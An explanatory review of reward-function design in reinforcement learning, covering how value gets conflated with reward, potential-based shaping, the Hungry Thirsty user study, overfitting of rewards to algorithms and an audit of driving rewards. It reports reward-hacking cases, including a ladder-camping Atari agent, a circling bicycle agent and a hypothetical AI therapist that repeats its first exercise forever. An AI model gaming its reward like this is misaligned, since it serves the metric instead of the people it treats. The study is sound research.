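Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for their example. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the conflated reward function earns -1 per step, the worst possible average. Their proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β², so for a β of 0.1 it needs an ε below about 0.03 and an M above 900. Because M and ε are chosen after the minimum degree of conflation, the theorem doesn't mean that a trace of conflation ruins every task. In the example with M = 100, a β of 0.01 would do no harm.

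They suggest that a task is sensitive to conflation when it has two properties:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In Hungry Thirsty, thirst keeps interrupting the agent's meals, but nothing stops the agent from standing at the water. There it is well placed to go and eat, and it can stay without making any progress towards the goal. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work.

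### Where the confusion comes from

The formal explanation of how value gets into rewards applies to reward functions learned from human choices. In *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person comparing two short clips of an agent looking for treasure, both of which end before the agent reaches it. The person will naturally prefer the clip that leaves the agent better placed, even if the agent received less reward along the way. The preference therefore depends on the rewards in each clip plus the value of its last state.

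A common learning method assumes that people compare clips only by the rewards in them. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns the value function, up to a constant, if people compare single steps from the same starting state and there are enough comparisons to link all the states. In their three-state example, training an agent on the learned function produces the worst policy whenever M is more than slightly above 1 and ε is small.

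In an earlier study of Atari games, researchers trained an agent on a learned reward function for Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect the learned reward for that position indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues' most practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If its learned reward function rewards short periods of resistance, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The researchers expect a well-intentioned provider to notice and fix this, but worry that the system would then exploit another intermediate goal.

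They say much less about hand-written reward functions. They note that designers often reward means as well as ends to speed up learning, and that this may often cause conflation, but it is not their focus. Applying their theorem to people like P25 is therefore a reasonable inference, but neither their paper nor the Hungry Thirsty study measured how much expert-written reward functions conflate means and ends.

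### Paying for a change instead of a level

Designers can reward progress safely if they add reward for a change in the agent's situation and subtract the same amount when the change is undone.

A designer who wants to encourage the Hungry Thirsty agent to drink might add a bonus, b, to the goal's own rewards for every step without thirst, which gives [0, b, 1, 1 + b]. When the food is nine steps away, staying at the water earns b per step. Trips for food earn 0.23 per step from eating, plus b for the 58% of the time when the agent isn't thirsty. Staying earns more once b exceeds about 0.54.

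The other way is to add b to the reward when the agent quenches its thirst and subtract b when thirst returns. An agent that stays at the water and never gets thirsty then gets no bonus. For an agent that makes trips for food, each reward for drinking cancels an earlier penalty for getting thirsty. The bonus doesn't change the long-run average reward of either policy, however large b is, so making trips remains the better choice.

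This is the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, with a potential of b when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. Rewards for changes in potential cancel out around any loop, whereas rewards for the level of the potential keep adding up with every lap. P25 could not have used this fix because the notebook accepted only one number per state, and a reward for change depends on two states.

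When future rewards are discounted, leaving the γ out of the shaping formula amounts to adding a reward of 1 - γ times the potential at every step. At γ = 0.99 this is only 1% of the potential, but it again rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state, and it could matter if the potentials are large compared with the real rewards.

The best-known failure of this kind is the bicycle agent that rode in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, paid it for progress towards the goal without charging it for lost progress. Its circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres and ran around its starting point. About half of each lap brought it closer to the goal and earned a reward, and the other half cost it nothing. (Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal, but the original passage has it circling the start.)

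Randløv and Alstrøm made an error similar to P25's, though their reward ranked directions of travel rather than states. Riding towards the goal is better than riding away from it, but the agent could collect the reward for riding towards it repeatedly without ever arriving.

An example in Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues shows that a large reward for reaching the goal doesn't stop an agent from going back and forth to collect points. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps long enough will collect more than it would by any direct route to the goal.

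The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. If the designer uses it, the expected shaped reward for an action becomes its advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent can't expect to gain reward by going around a loop. Marklund and colleagues found that using the value itself as the reward can produce the worst policy, whereas using the optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies. They also note that agents trained on a learned approximation of the advantage did poorly in a set of episodic tasks in experiments by Knox and others.

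### When a ranking is enough

In some tasks, a ranking is enough to compare two policies. Suppose that, for every rank on the designer's list, one policy spends at least as much of its time at or above that rank as the other does. Then it earns at least as much on average under any set of numbers that follows the ranking, regardless of the gaps between them.

Under P25's ranking, neither policy passes this test. Trips for food put the agent in the best state 20% of the time, and staying at the water never does. But an agent that stays is always in one of the best two states, compared with 58% of the time for one that makes the trips. Which policy earns more reward therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the ranked states.

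The test is easy to pass when the agent can reach the best state and stay there, because its average reward over a long enough run approaches the highest reward on the list, whatever the other numbers are. This can also produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. Before their computational experiments, Booth and colleagues discarded every function that rewarded "hungry only" at least as highly as both of the states without hunger, because the agent would have no reason to leave the water.

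A ranking is also harmless if only the next reward counts, as when each decision stands alone or the discount factor is 0. It is also enough when there are just two ranks and all runs have the same length, because the size of the one gap between them doesn't then affect the optimal policy. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could have described the task correctly by giving all the "not hungry" states one reward and all the "hungry" states any lower one, but P25 made finer distinctions, and these caused the trouble.

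The first stage of the bicycle project was close to this simple case. Randløv (1998) explained in a popular article for a Danish physics magazine, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), that the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. For balancing, that was nearly true. The agent was punished when the bicycle fell over and received no other feedback. Once it had learned, it could stay upright indefinitely. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

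Even there, ranking upright above fallen would not have been enough, because a fall ended the run. If a designer had given -1 for every upright step and -2 for a fall, the ranking would have been the same, but the agent would have done best to fall as quickly as possible.

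## How often do experts' reward functions fail to describe the task?

P25's agent stays at the water and never eats. Booth and colleagues checked the final submissions of all 30 participants for such failures, and 16 (53%) did not encode the task. For each of these 16, the optimal policy in at least one layout of the grid kept the agent fed for fewer steps than was possible.

### How the test works

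Watching a trained agent can't separate a bad reward function from a failure to learn, so Booth and colleagues computed optimal policies directly. For a given placement of the food and water, they did the following:

1. They computed the best policy for the sparse reward function, [0, 0, 1, 1], with a discount factor of 0.99.
2. They computed the best policy for the participant's reward function, with the discount factor the participant had chosen.
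3. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, using a fixed random seed, and counted the steps without hunger.
4. If the two policies averaged the same number of hunger-free steps, they called the participant's function valid for that placement.

A function encodes the task only if it is valid in all 12 placements of the food and water.

The first two steps use value iteration, a standard method for solving small problems exactly or nearly so. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and then improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps:

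V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions, of the expected reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state

Booth and colleagues stopped when the changes fell below 0.01. The best policy then takes the action with the highest expected total in each state. The method requires the rules of the environment, including the 10% chance of thirst, and must visit every state. That is easy in Hungry Thirsty, which has only 64 states on the small grid (16 cells, each with four combinations of hunger and thirst), but impossible for most real tasks.

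The comparison uses the task metric, so participants could pass without writing the sparse function. Any four numbers that led to as much eating as the sparse function would pass, including numbers chosen to speed up learning.

### Results by distance

| Grid | Participants | Nearest and farthest distance | Valid at the nearest | Valid at the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 5 and 16 steps | 10 (83%) | 4 (33%) |
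| 4×4 | 18 | 3 and 9 steps | 15 (83%) | 10 (56%) |
| Both | 30 | | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Most participants wrote functions that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half wrote functions that still worked when the two were as far apart as possible. By these counts, at least 11 of the 16 failures came from people whose function worked in the adjacent-corner layout.

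The failure rate was higher on the larger grid, but the groups are small. If grid size made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The overall failure rate is also uncertain. If we treat the 30 participants as a random sample of similar people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%.

The table implies that five functions failed even in the easy layout, but an appendix to the paper by Booth and colleagues puts the number at six. The paper also reports that 22 people tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, which fits six better. Only two participants tried only one function, so if 25 submissions had been valid, at least 23 would have come from people who tried several. Six failures would lower the success rate in the easy layout from 83% to 80% and leave the 53% unchanged.

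It isn't hard to see why distance matters so much. Suppose a designer starts from the sparse function and adds a reward, b, for being hungry but not thirsty, which gives [0, b, 1, 1]. On the same assumptions as the calculations for P25, with no discounting, the agent does best to stay at the water forever once b is too large:

| Distance from water to food | Largest b that still makes trips for food worthwhile |
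|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.71 |
| 5 steps | 0.57 |
| 9 steps | 0.37 |
| 16 steps | 0.17 |

A designer who sets b to 0.5 gets the right behaviour in the easy layout of each grid but the wrong behaviour in the hard layout.

### P23 saw the problem coming

P23's function, [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], is one of those valid only in the easy layout. By the same calculation, trips for food earn 0.51 per step at five steps and 0.47 at six, while staying at the water earns 0.50, so at six steps the optimal policy switches from making trips to staying at the water.

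P23 had warned against rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, and said that penalizing it for being both hungry and thirsty would make things worse. The function P23 submitted does both. The penalty is so small that removing it wouldn't help. The problem is the first 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 would have fixed the function at nine steps, but at 16 steps it would have to be below about 0.12.

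P23 understood the principle and got the direction of the effect right. But whether 0.5 is too much depends on how far apart the food and water are and how often thirst returns, and the only ways to find out are to calculate it or to train an agent in a hard layout. Someone who trains an agent with the food three steps from the water will see it eat well and get no sign that the reward function could fail in a harder layout.

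### Failure through the discount factor

The test used each participant's own discount factor, so people could also fail by choosing a bad one. Changing the discount factor can change the best choice even when every reward stays the same, as in Knox's example of the two loops. An agent at the water can stay there for a predictable reward, whereas a trip for food starts with a walk on which it may get thirsty, and the meals come later.

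One of the functions participants tried during the sessions, [-1, -0.4, 0.3, 1], shows how much this can matter. The table gives average rewards per step for an agent that has just had a drink and is nine steps from the food. The discount factor gives later steps less weight in these averages.

| Discount factor | Steps until a reward counts for a tenth | Staying at the water | Trips for food | Better policy |
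|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | -0.40 | -0.43 | Staying |
| 0.99 | 229 | -0.40 | -0.35 | Trips |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | -0.40 | -0.34 | Trips |

Which policy is better changes at a discount factor of about 0.93. At 0.9, most of the meals are too far in the future to make up for the risk of walking back thirsty. At 0.99, even the last of the 200 steps counts for 13% of its full value, and raising the discount factor further makes little difference, though it would matter in longer tasks. In Knox's driving example, going from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the time until a reward counts for a tenth of its full value from 23 seconds to almost four minutes. Knox adds that the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen never use a discount factor above 0.999 and usually use 0.99 or lower.

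Muslimani and colleagues treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair, because ranking trajectories requires both. On that view, a participant who submits good rewards with a bad discount factor has described the wrong task and should fail the test. But Knox distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from one that only helps the algorithm learn, which is a reason not to blame the participant. The notebook had only one discount factor, listed among the algorithm's settings, so a participant who lowered it to make training more stable could not tell the researchers that the task itself was unchanged.

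The paper does not report which discount factors people chose, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 failures would disappear at 0.99. Rerunning the test with 0.99 for everyone would answer this with little effort.

### Were the participants trying to pass?

Participants could earn a bonus for training one of the best agents, but nobody asked them for a faithful description of the task, which is what the test measured. A function with a loophole may be sensible to submit if the chosen algorithm is unlikely to find the loophole. The 53% is therefore the failure rate for functions written to train a good agent, and the rate might be lower among people who were told that someone would compute the optimal policy.

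Designers in real projects are usually in the same position. Knox observes that most problems in practice have only one reward function, already shaped, which must both state the task and guide the learner. If designers write it only to guide the learner, it will describe the task less well. Their motives also don't change what the function rewards, and a later user with a stronger algorithm may find the loophole.

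A related complaint is that some participants may never have seen the hard layout. The notebook chose new corners for every agent. If all 12 placements were equally likely, a third of them put the food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained only the required three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing that layout. *LiveTune* (2023), which describes a tool for adjusting settings during training and uses the same task, likewise attributes the failures to incorrect assumptions about where the food and water are in relation to each other.

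That fits the people whose functions worked only in the easy layout better than it fits the five or six who failed there too. The instructions also said that both corners were random, so participants could have considered the worst case. Still, imagining a layout that hasn't appeared on the screen takes some effort, and I would expect a participant who watched an agent starve in the far corner to do better than one who didn't.

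### Students, one hour and one small grid

Most participants were students, including seven undergraduates. They had an hour, part of which they spent reading instructions and waiting for agents to train. An engineer with a month to work and a colleague to check the numbers might well do better.

On the other hand, the task was about as easy as reward design gets. Participants had to choose four numbers, the notebook plotted the true measure of success, and the stated goal was to "teach an agent to eat as much as possible". Translating that goal directly into rewards gives [0, 0, 1, 1], which is quick to write and passes the test at once. In her thesis, Booth stresses that experts made these errors "even in a trivial setting". "Trivial" may be a little too strong, since the researchers shrank the grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle with it.

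Hungry Thirsty also has a place where the agent can stay comfortable forever without achieving anything. Experts' reward functions may fail less often on tasks without such a place and more often on tasks with several. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain and that their method needs a known measure of success, which many real tasks lack.

In an earlier study, *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. Each expert was aiming for their own preferred style of driving, so there was no correct reward function to compare theirs with. He and Dragan therefore counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the track or stopping. These counts can reveal bad driving, but a car that commits no violations may still be driving in a way its designer didn't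 want.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) provides some support from other tasks. It also used value iteration to check reward functions, but these were written by people without AI expertise for three simple robot tasks. In the main study, 24 of 45 reward functions (53%) were wrong. The match with the earlier 53% is a coincidence, because the tasks and the standard for passing were different, but the result shows that the problem also occurs outside the grid with food and water in the corners.

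### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The test classifies a reward function as invalid whether it makes the agent miss a few meals or starve. The paper doesn't report how many hunger-free steps each invalid function lost. Many of the losses in this task were probably large, because an agent that stays at the water never eats. The paper also doesn't mention any tolerance when it compares the two averages, so it is unclear how the researchers treated near misses.

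The stopping rule could also cause failures. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sparse function's values settle to within 0.01 after about seven sweeps, and the computation stops. If each sweep updates all the states together, the food's reward has not yet affected the value of a cell nine steps away, so the computed policy has no reason to move toward the food from there. A participant with perfect rewards could therefore fail only because the computation stopped too early. This probably affected few people, if any, since it takes an unusually low discount factor.

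The test is lenient in that it considers only the optimal policy. Two reward functions can share an optimal policy and still rank other trajectories differently. Muslimani and colleagues argue that considering only the optimal policy is too narrow when people care about how the agent performs while it is still learning.

Another function that a participant tried, [-1, -0.7, -0.5, 1], correctly makes trips for food the best policy when the food is nine steps away. But it gives the higher return to the worse of two poor 200-step runs. In the first, the agent stays at the water throughout and never eats, for an undiscounted return of -140. In the second, it starts at the food, gets 11 steps without hunger, and then stands there hungry and thirsty for the remaining 189, for a return of about -180. The second run is better on the task metric. An agent that is still learning could therefore be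 drawn towards the water for some time before it discovers anything better.

### Was ranking the cause?

In their results, Booth and colleagues call inattention to accumulated reward the main cause of invalid functions, but in their discussion they call it only "one candidate cause". The second description fits the evidence better. To show that ranking states explains most of the failures, one would need to compare the failure rates of people who ranked states and people who did not.

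The paper and its appendices contain no such table. Booth and colleagues have released code and data, which may allow other researchers to build one, but the published totals don't settle the matter. About 25 participants made remarks that ranked the states and five didn't. Even if all five of the others succeeded, at least nine of the 14 people with valid functions must have ranked the states too, so the habit doesn't reliably lead to failure. The totals allow two very different pictures:

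| | Failure rate among the 25 who ranked states | Failure rate among the other 5 |
|---|---|---|
| If all 5 others succeeded | 64% | 0% |
| If all 5 others failed | 44% | 100% |

In the first case, ranking looks harmful. In the second, people who ranked states did better than people who didn't.

The results for the nine or so participants who mentioned accumulated reward are also hard to interpret. At least one of them, P23, failed, so their failure rate could be anywhere from 11% (with 71% for everyone else) to 100% (with 33% for everyone else). If only P23 failed, teaching people to think about accumulation would look very promising. If most of the nine failed, people would need help with the arithmetic as well.

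## What goes wrong when a reward function is tuned by trial and error?

Designers who work by trial and error propose a reward function, train an agent on it, watch the result and revise. Knox adds a step that is easy to overlook: before training, the designer picks a learning algorithm to test the function with. A designer who keeps the same algorithm from one round to the next never sees what the reward function does by itself, only what one learner makes of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the aim of the loop as a formula:

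R\* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, A_M is the procedure that trains a policy in environment M, and F is the score of the trained policy. Because the formula includes the training procedure, changing that procedure can change which reward function is best. Testing whether a reward function encodes the task involves no training, so a function can pass that test and still produce a policy that scores badly, or fail it and still produce one that scores well.

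### What overfitting means here

Booth and colleagues call a reward function r₁ overfitted to some learning contexts, D₁, if another function r₂ does worse than r₁ in those contexts but better across a wider range of contexts, D:

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

M is the task metric, and E[M | r, D] is the average score on M of policies trained with the reward function r in contexts drawn from the distribution D. A context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment.

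The idea of overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and then do badly on new ones, so researchers hold back some examples for a final test. Tuning a reward function by trial and error has no such step, although a designer could hold back a learning algorithm and test the finished reward function with it.

The definition doesn't specify how wide D should be. If a designer will only ever use one algorithm with one group of settings, a reward function tuned for that context isn't overfitted in any way that matters.

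### Thousands of reward functions under different settings

To see how much the context matters, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Each of the four rewards came from the set {±1, ±0.5, ±0.1, ±0.05, 0}, and the researchers dropped functions that obviously rewarded staying at the water. (The filter as they state it would leave 3,996 functions, so the code presumably used a looser one.)

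The agents used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return for every action in every state and adjusts its estimates after each step. The researchers compared discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves an estimate. They trained ten agents per reward function and setting, for 2,000 episodes each, and counted hunger-free steps over all of training.

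Some functions did well under one setting and very badly under another. The researchers retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times to rule out luck. With the reward function [-1, -1, -1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 hunger-free steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 but only 6 at 0.99.

This function describes the same task at both discount factors. In runs of equal length, adding 1 to every reward, which gives [0, 0, 0, 1.1], changes how the agent learns but not the optimal policy. If the estimates start near zero, a reward of -1 at almost every step lowers them towards -1/(1 - γ), which is -100 at γ = 0.99 and -5 at γ = 0.8. While they fall, the actions the agent has tried least look best, so it keeps exploring when it should be eating. With a learning rate of 0.05, and if all the estimates fall together, an estimate needs about 1,400 updates to get halfway to -100 but only about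 70 to get halfway to -5. Each estimate gets fewer than 1,000 updates on average in the training run.

The function [-0.05, -0.1, 1, 0.5] fails for a different reason. It produced about 50 hunger-free steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99, and 5 with a discount factor of 0.5. It penalises being hungry slightly more when the agent isn't thirsty, so drinking immediately lowers the reward, and the meal that would make up for this is at least three steps away. At 0.5, the meal counts for an eighth of its value or less, which changes the task, because a thirsty agent at the water now does best never to drink. Booth and colleagues count both kinds of failure as overfitting because they treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, but better exploration could help only with the first.

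The best function also differed from setting to setting, though partly by luck. At a discount factor of 0.99, the winner was [-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the goal's own function, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. When the researchers retrained the leading functions 1,000 times, this one also matched or beat the winners at the other two discount factors. At 0.8, it averaged 54 hunger-free steps per episode, against 44 for that setting's winner. These were the only two of 18 comparisons in which a setting's own winner did not come out ahead. But at the higher learning rate, the same function averaged only 27 steps, against 38 for that setting's winner.

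### How well do the rankings agree?

To compare whole rankings, Booth and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of reward functions and check whether two contexts agree on which of the pair does better. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in agreement - pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

If one context ranks three functions A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. A value of 1 means identical rankings, -1 means opposite ones, and 0 means knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The researchers used a version, τ_b, that adjusts for ties.

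They repeated the comparison for four algorithms, using the 107 functions from the user study. All 107 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners. The last column below converts tau into the approximate share of pairs on which two contexts agree.

| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Tau | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
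| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | -0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | -0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | -0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | -0.08 | 46% |

For most pairs of algorithms, knowing which of two reward functions works better with one algorithm barely helps predict which works better with the other. With only 107 reward functions, each rank correlation (tau) is uncertain by about ±0.13, but that margin is small enough to rule out strong agreement.

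These figures probably overstate the effect of the context, though. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and if many functions fail in both contexts, their relative ranking is mostly chance. Both problems push tau towards zero even when the same functions are good in both contexts. The paper doesn't report the tau between two separate batches of runs in the same context, which would be a useful baseline.

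### One function, two algorithms

The function [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] was among the best of the 107 for DDQN. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents collected 232,055 hunger-free steps on average, or 46 per episode. A2C agents collected 107 hunger-free steps in total, about one every 47 episodes.

Booth and colleagues chose this case for its large gap, so we would expect the gap to shrink somewhat when they ran it another 30 times. DDQN then averaged about 28 steps per episode and A2C about 3, still a ninefold difference.

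The second reward in the list is a likely cause. An agent waiting at the water earns 0.2 per step. By the same calculation as for P25, trips for food earn 0.40 per step when the food is five steps away, so making trips is the better policy, but the agent has to discover it. DDQN keeps its last 5,000 steps in memory and learns from them repeatedly, so one meal found by chance can influence many updates. A2C learns from short stretches of recent experience and then discards them, so it could easily settle at the water before it has eaten often enough to learn that trips for food earn more. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the fact that A2C did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives no reward for waiting.

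### Did the participants overfit?

Reward functions can be sensitive to context even if people choose well among them. To check people's choices, Booth and colleagues trained agents on every function each participant had tried, including the one they submitted, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C rather than the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if one of the rejected functions beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 hunger-free steps under at least one of the three algorithms.

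Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) met this criterion.

P20 is the clearest case. P20 tried [-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN (28 hunger-free steps per episode), and then submitted [-5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031 (0.2 hunger-free steps per episode). Dividing the second function by 100 gives [-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is very close to the first. By the calculation used for P25, both make trips for food the best policy when the food is nine steps away. The main change was the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect the optimal policy but greatly affects a neural network that has to predict returns a hundred times larger. P20's submission also had one of the largest gaps between PPO and A2C, so a designer who tested it with the better of those two would have had less reason to worry.

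P20 would count under almost any threshold, but other participants might not. The threshold of 20,000 steps is spread over 5,000 episodes, so it is only four steps per episode. Ten-run averages can be off by much more than 20,000, since DDQN's score fell by more than 90,000 when [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] was rerun. Each participant also had several rejected functions and three algorithms, so a gap of 20,000 had several opportunities to arise by chance.

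An appendix uses a stricter measure, the average score over all three algorithms, with the same threshold. By that measure, 11 of 24 people (46%) overfitted, or 50% if we exclude the two who tried only one function and so could not have overfitted. P28, one of the 11, submitted a function that averaged 8,793 after rejecting one that averaged 35,367. With a threshold of 27,000, P28 would not have counted as overfitting. The paper doesn't report how the totals change with the threshold.

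The test also checks only half of the definition of overfitting. A participant who overfitted should have submitted a function that did better than the alternatives in their own context, but the researchers excluded that context. Some of the 15 may simply have chosen a worse function, perhaps because their last agent got an easy layout by chance. The result does show that people often had a better function than the one they submitted.

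### Beyond Hungry Thirsty

No direct replication of the user study seems to have appeared by late 2026, but larger tasks provide related evidence. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, varied one reward weight and one algorithm setting together for PPO agents learning Lunar Lander. They tested 100 values of each in every combination and trained ten agents per combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair.

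The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the settings, the best weight for velocity depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly depended on them at all. Some parts of a reward function therefore seem more sensitive to the settings than others, and a designer could in principle find out which parts need retuning.

Dierkes and colleagues also let a search program tune the weights, the settings or both. In Humanoid, where a simulated robot must walk as far as possible, PPO scored 4,464 when the program tuned only the weights, 4,826 with only the settings tuned, and 5,433 with both. In Ant, an easier walking task, tuning both was no better than tuning the settings alone. The experiment didn't involve human designers or compare rankings of whole functions, so it supports the general idea but doesn't confirm the near-zero correlations on the grid.

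### The best reward for a given learner

On an older view, a designer should fit the reward to the learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish fitness, which the designer uses to judge an agent's life, from reward, which the agent learns from. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. This reward function need not resemble the fitness function.

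They tested this in the original Hungry Thirsty, where the agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart. Fitness was the number of hunger-free steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions with Q-learning, using the best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid for each. This makes the comparison fairer than using the same fixed settings for every reward function.

The winning reward function, [-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5], beat every function that distinguished only between hungry and not hungry. The important part is the 0.04 difference between its first two numbers, which is a small penalty for being thirsty as well as hungry. An agent that has just started learning may take a long time to find out that drinking eventually leads to food, but it notices immediately when the penalty ends. Every function that beat the best hunger-only one had such a penalty, and performance peaked sharply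 when the penalty was 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents spent less time thirsty but also ate less.

Functions that gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent explores more when its initial estimates turn out too optimistic, which doesn't happen without negative rewards. Too much of this effect ruined [-1, -1, -1, 0.1] at a discount factor of 0.99, but a smaller amount helps.

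The two papers disagree more about what a reward function is for than about the facts. Singh and colleagues treat it as part of the agent, like a learning rate, so it doesn't need to work for other agents. Booth and colleagues consider functions that other people will reuse as a statement of the task. A grant abstract on Grantome about the "optimal rewards problem" limits the case for giving agents goals separate from the task metric to computationally bounded agents. A learner that always found the optimal policy would need only the task metric.

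### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose that designers define two rewards. The first states the problem and stays fixed. The second is a setting of the algorithm that helps it learn, and anyone who changes the algorithm can change this reward too. In the work of Singh and colleagues, fitness would be the first reward and the optimal reward would be the second.

Knox similarly advises designers to write a reward function without shaping first, then add a separate shaping function if the agent needs one, and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards. Keeping the two functions separate also lets each have its own discount factor.

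Some researchers already work this way. Dierkes and colleagues score each trained policy on a task objective, such as landing time, that the agent never sees during training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the original reward function but gives the learner a separate, designed one. A teacher revises the designed function in rounds, using the learning algorithm as an explicit input.

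Separating the task definition from the shaping doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. The notebook in the user study plotted the number of hunger-free steps next to the return, and 15 of 22 people still overfitted by the researchers' measure. A plot of the true score only shows how well a reward function works in the context plotted. Separation helps mainly because a later user can discard the shaping and still know what the task was. The designer also has to define the task correctly, and on a real task that may be the harder job.

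### Comparing algorithms

In an ablation study, researchers remove one component of an algorithm and see whether performance drops. Booth and colleagues point out that if the researchers tuned the reward function with the component in place, a drop may only mean that the function no longer suits the algorithm. Similarly, a new method may beat an old one only because researchers tuned the reward function for the new one. With [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN looks nine times as good as A2C, but a fair comparison would also test A2C with [0, 0, 1, 1], the function that suited it best.

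Standard benchmarks can have the same problem. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. If a benchmark's designers tuned its rewards with one algorithm, every later comparison on it may favour similar algorithms.

The problem is worse when researchers also use the tuned reward function to evaluate agents. Suppose the food is 16 steps from the water and two agents learn from the reward function [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. One stays at the water, never eats, and earns a return of 40 over 200 steps. The other makes trips for food and earns about 26, so ranking the agents by return would put the first one ahead.

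Researchers can avoid this by scoring every algorithm on the task metric. To also make the comparison fair, they could either give all the algorithms the same unshaped reward function or tune a separate one for each, with the same number of attempts. Separate tuning takes more work, but careful researchers already tune learning rates this way.

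## Do reward functions used in real projects show the same errors?

The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had an hour and an unfamiliar task, so haste may explain some of their errors. Researchers who publish a reward function have usually had much longer. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach a program to drive. Thirteen came from leading robotics and machine learning venues and were all the papers on the subject that the auditors could find there. The other six came from respected venues that focus more on autonomous driving.

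Knox and colleagues chose ten of the 19 papers to describe in full, and they say the choice was arbitrary. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors.

### Eight sanity checks

The audit uses eight checks, most of which don't require a trained agent. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

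| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the car drives rather than what the drive achieves, with no argument that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in full discussed whether it was safe |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people would all rank one way, but whose returns put them the other way round | 7 of 9 functions failed |
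| 3. Risk tolerance | A chance of crashing that people would refuse but that still gives a higher expected return than staying put | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in a trained agent that increase its return | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a charge for repairs | No count |
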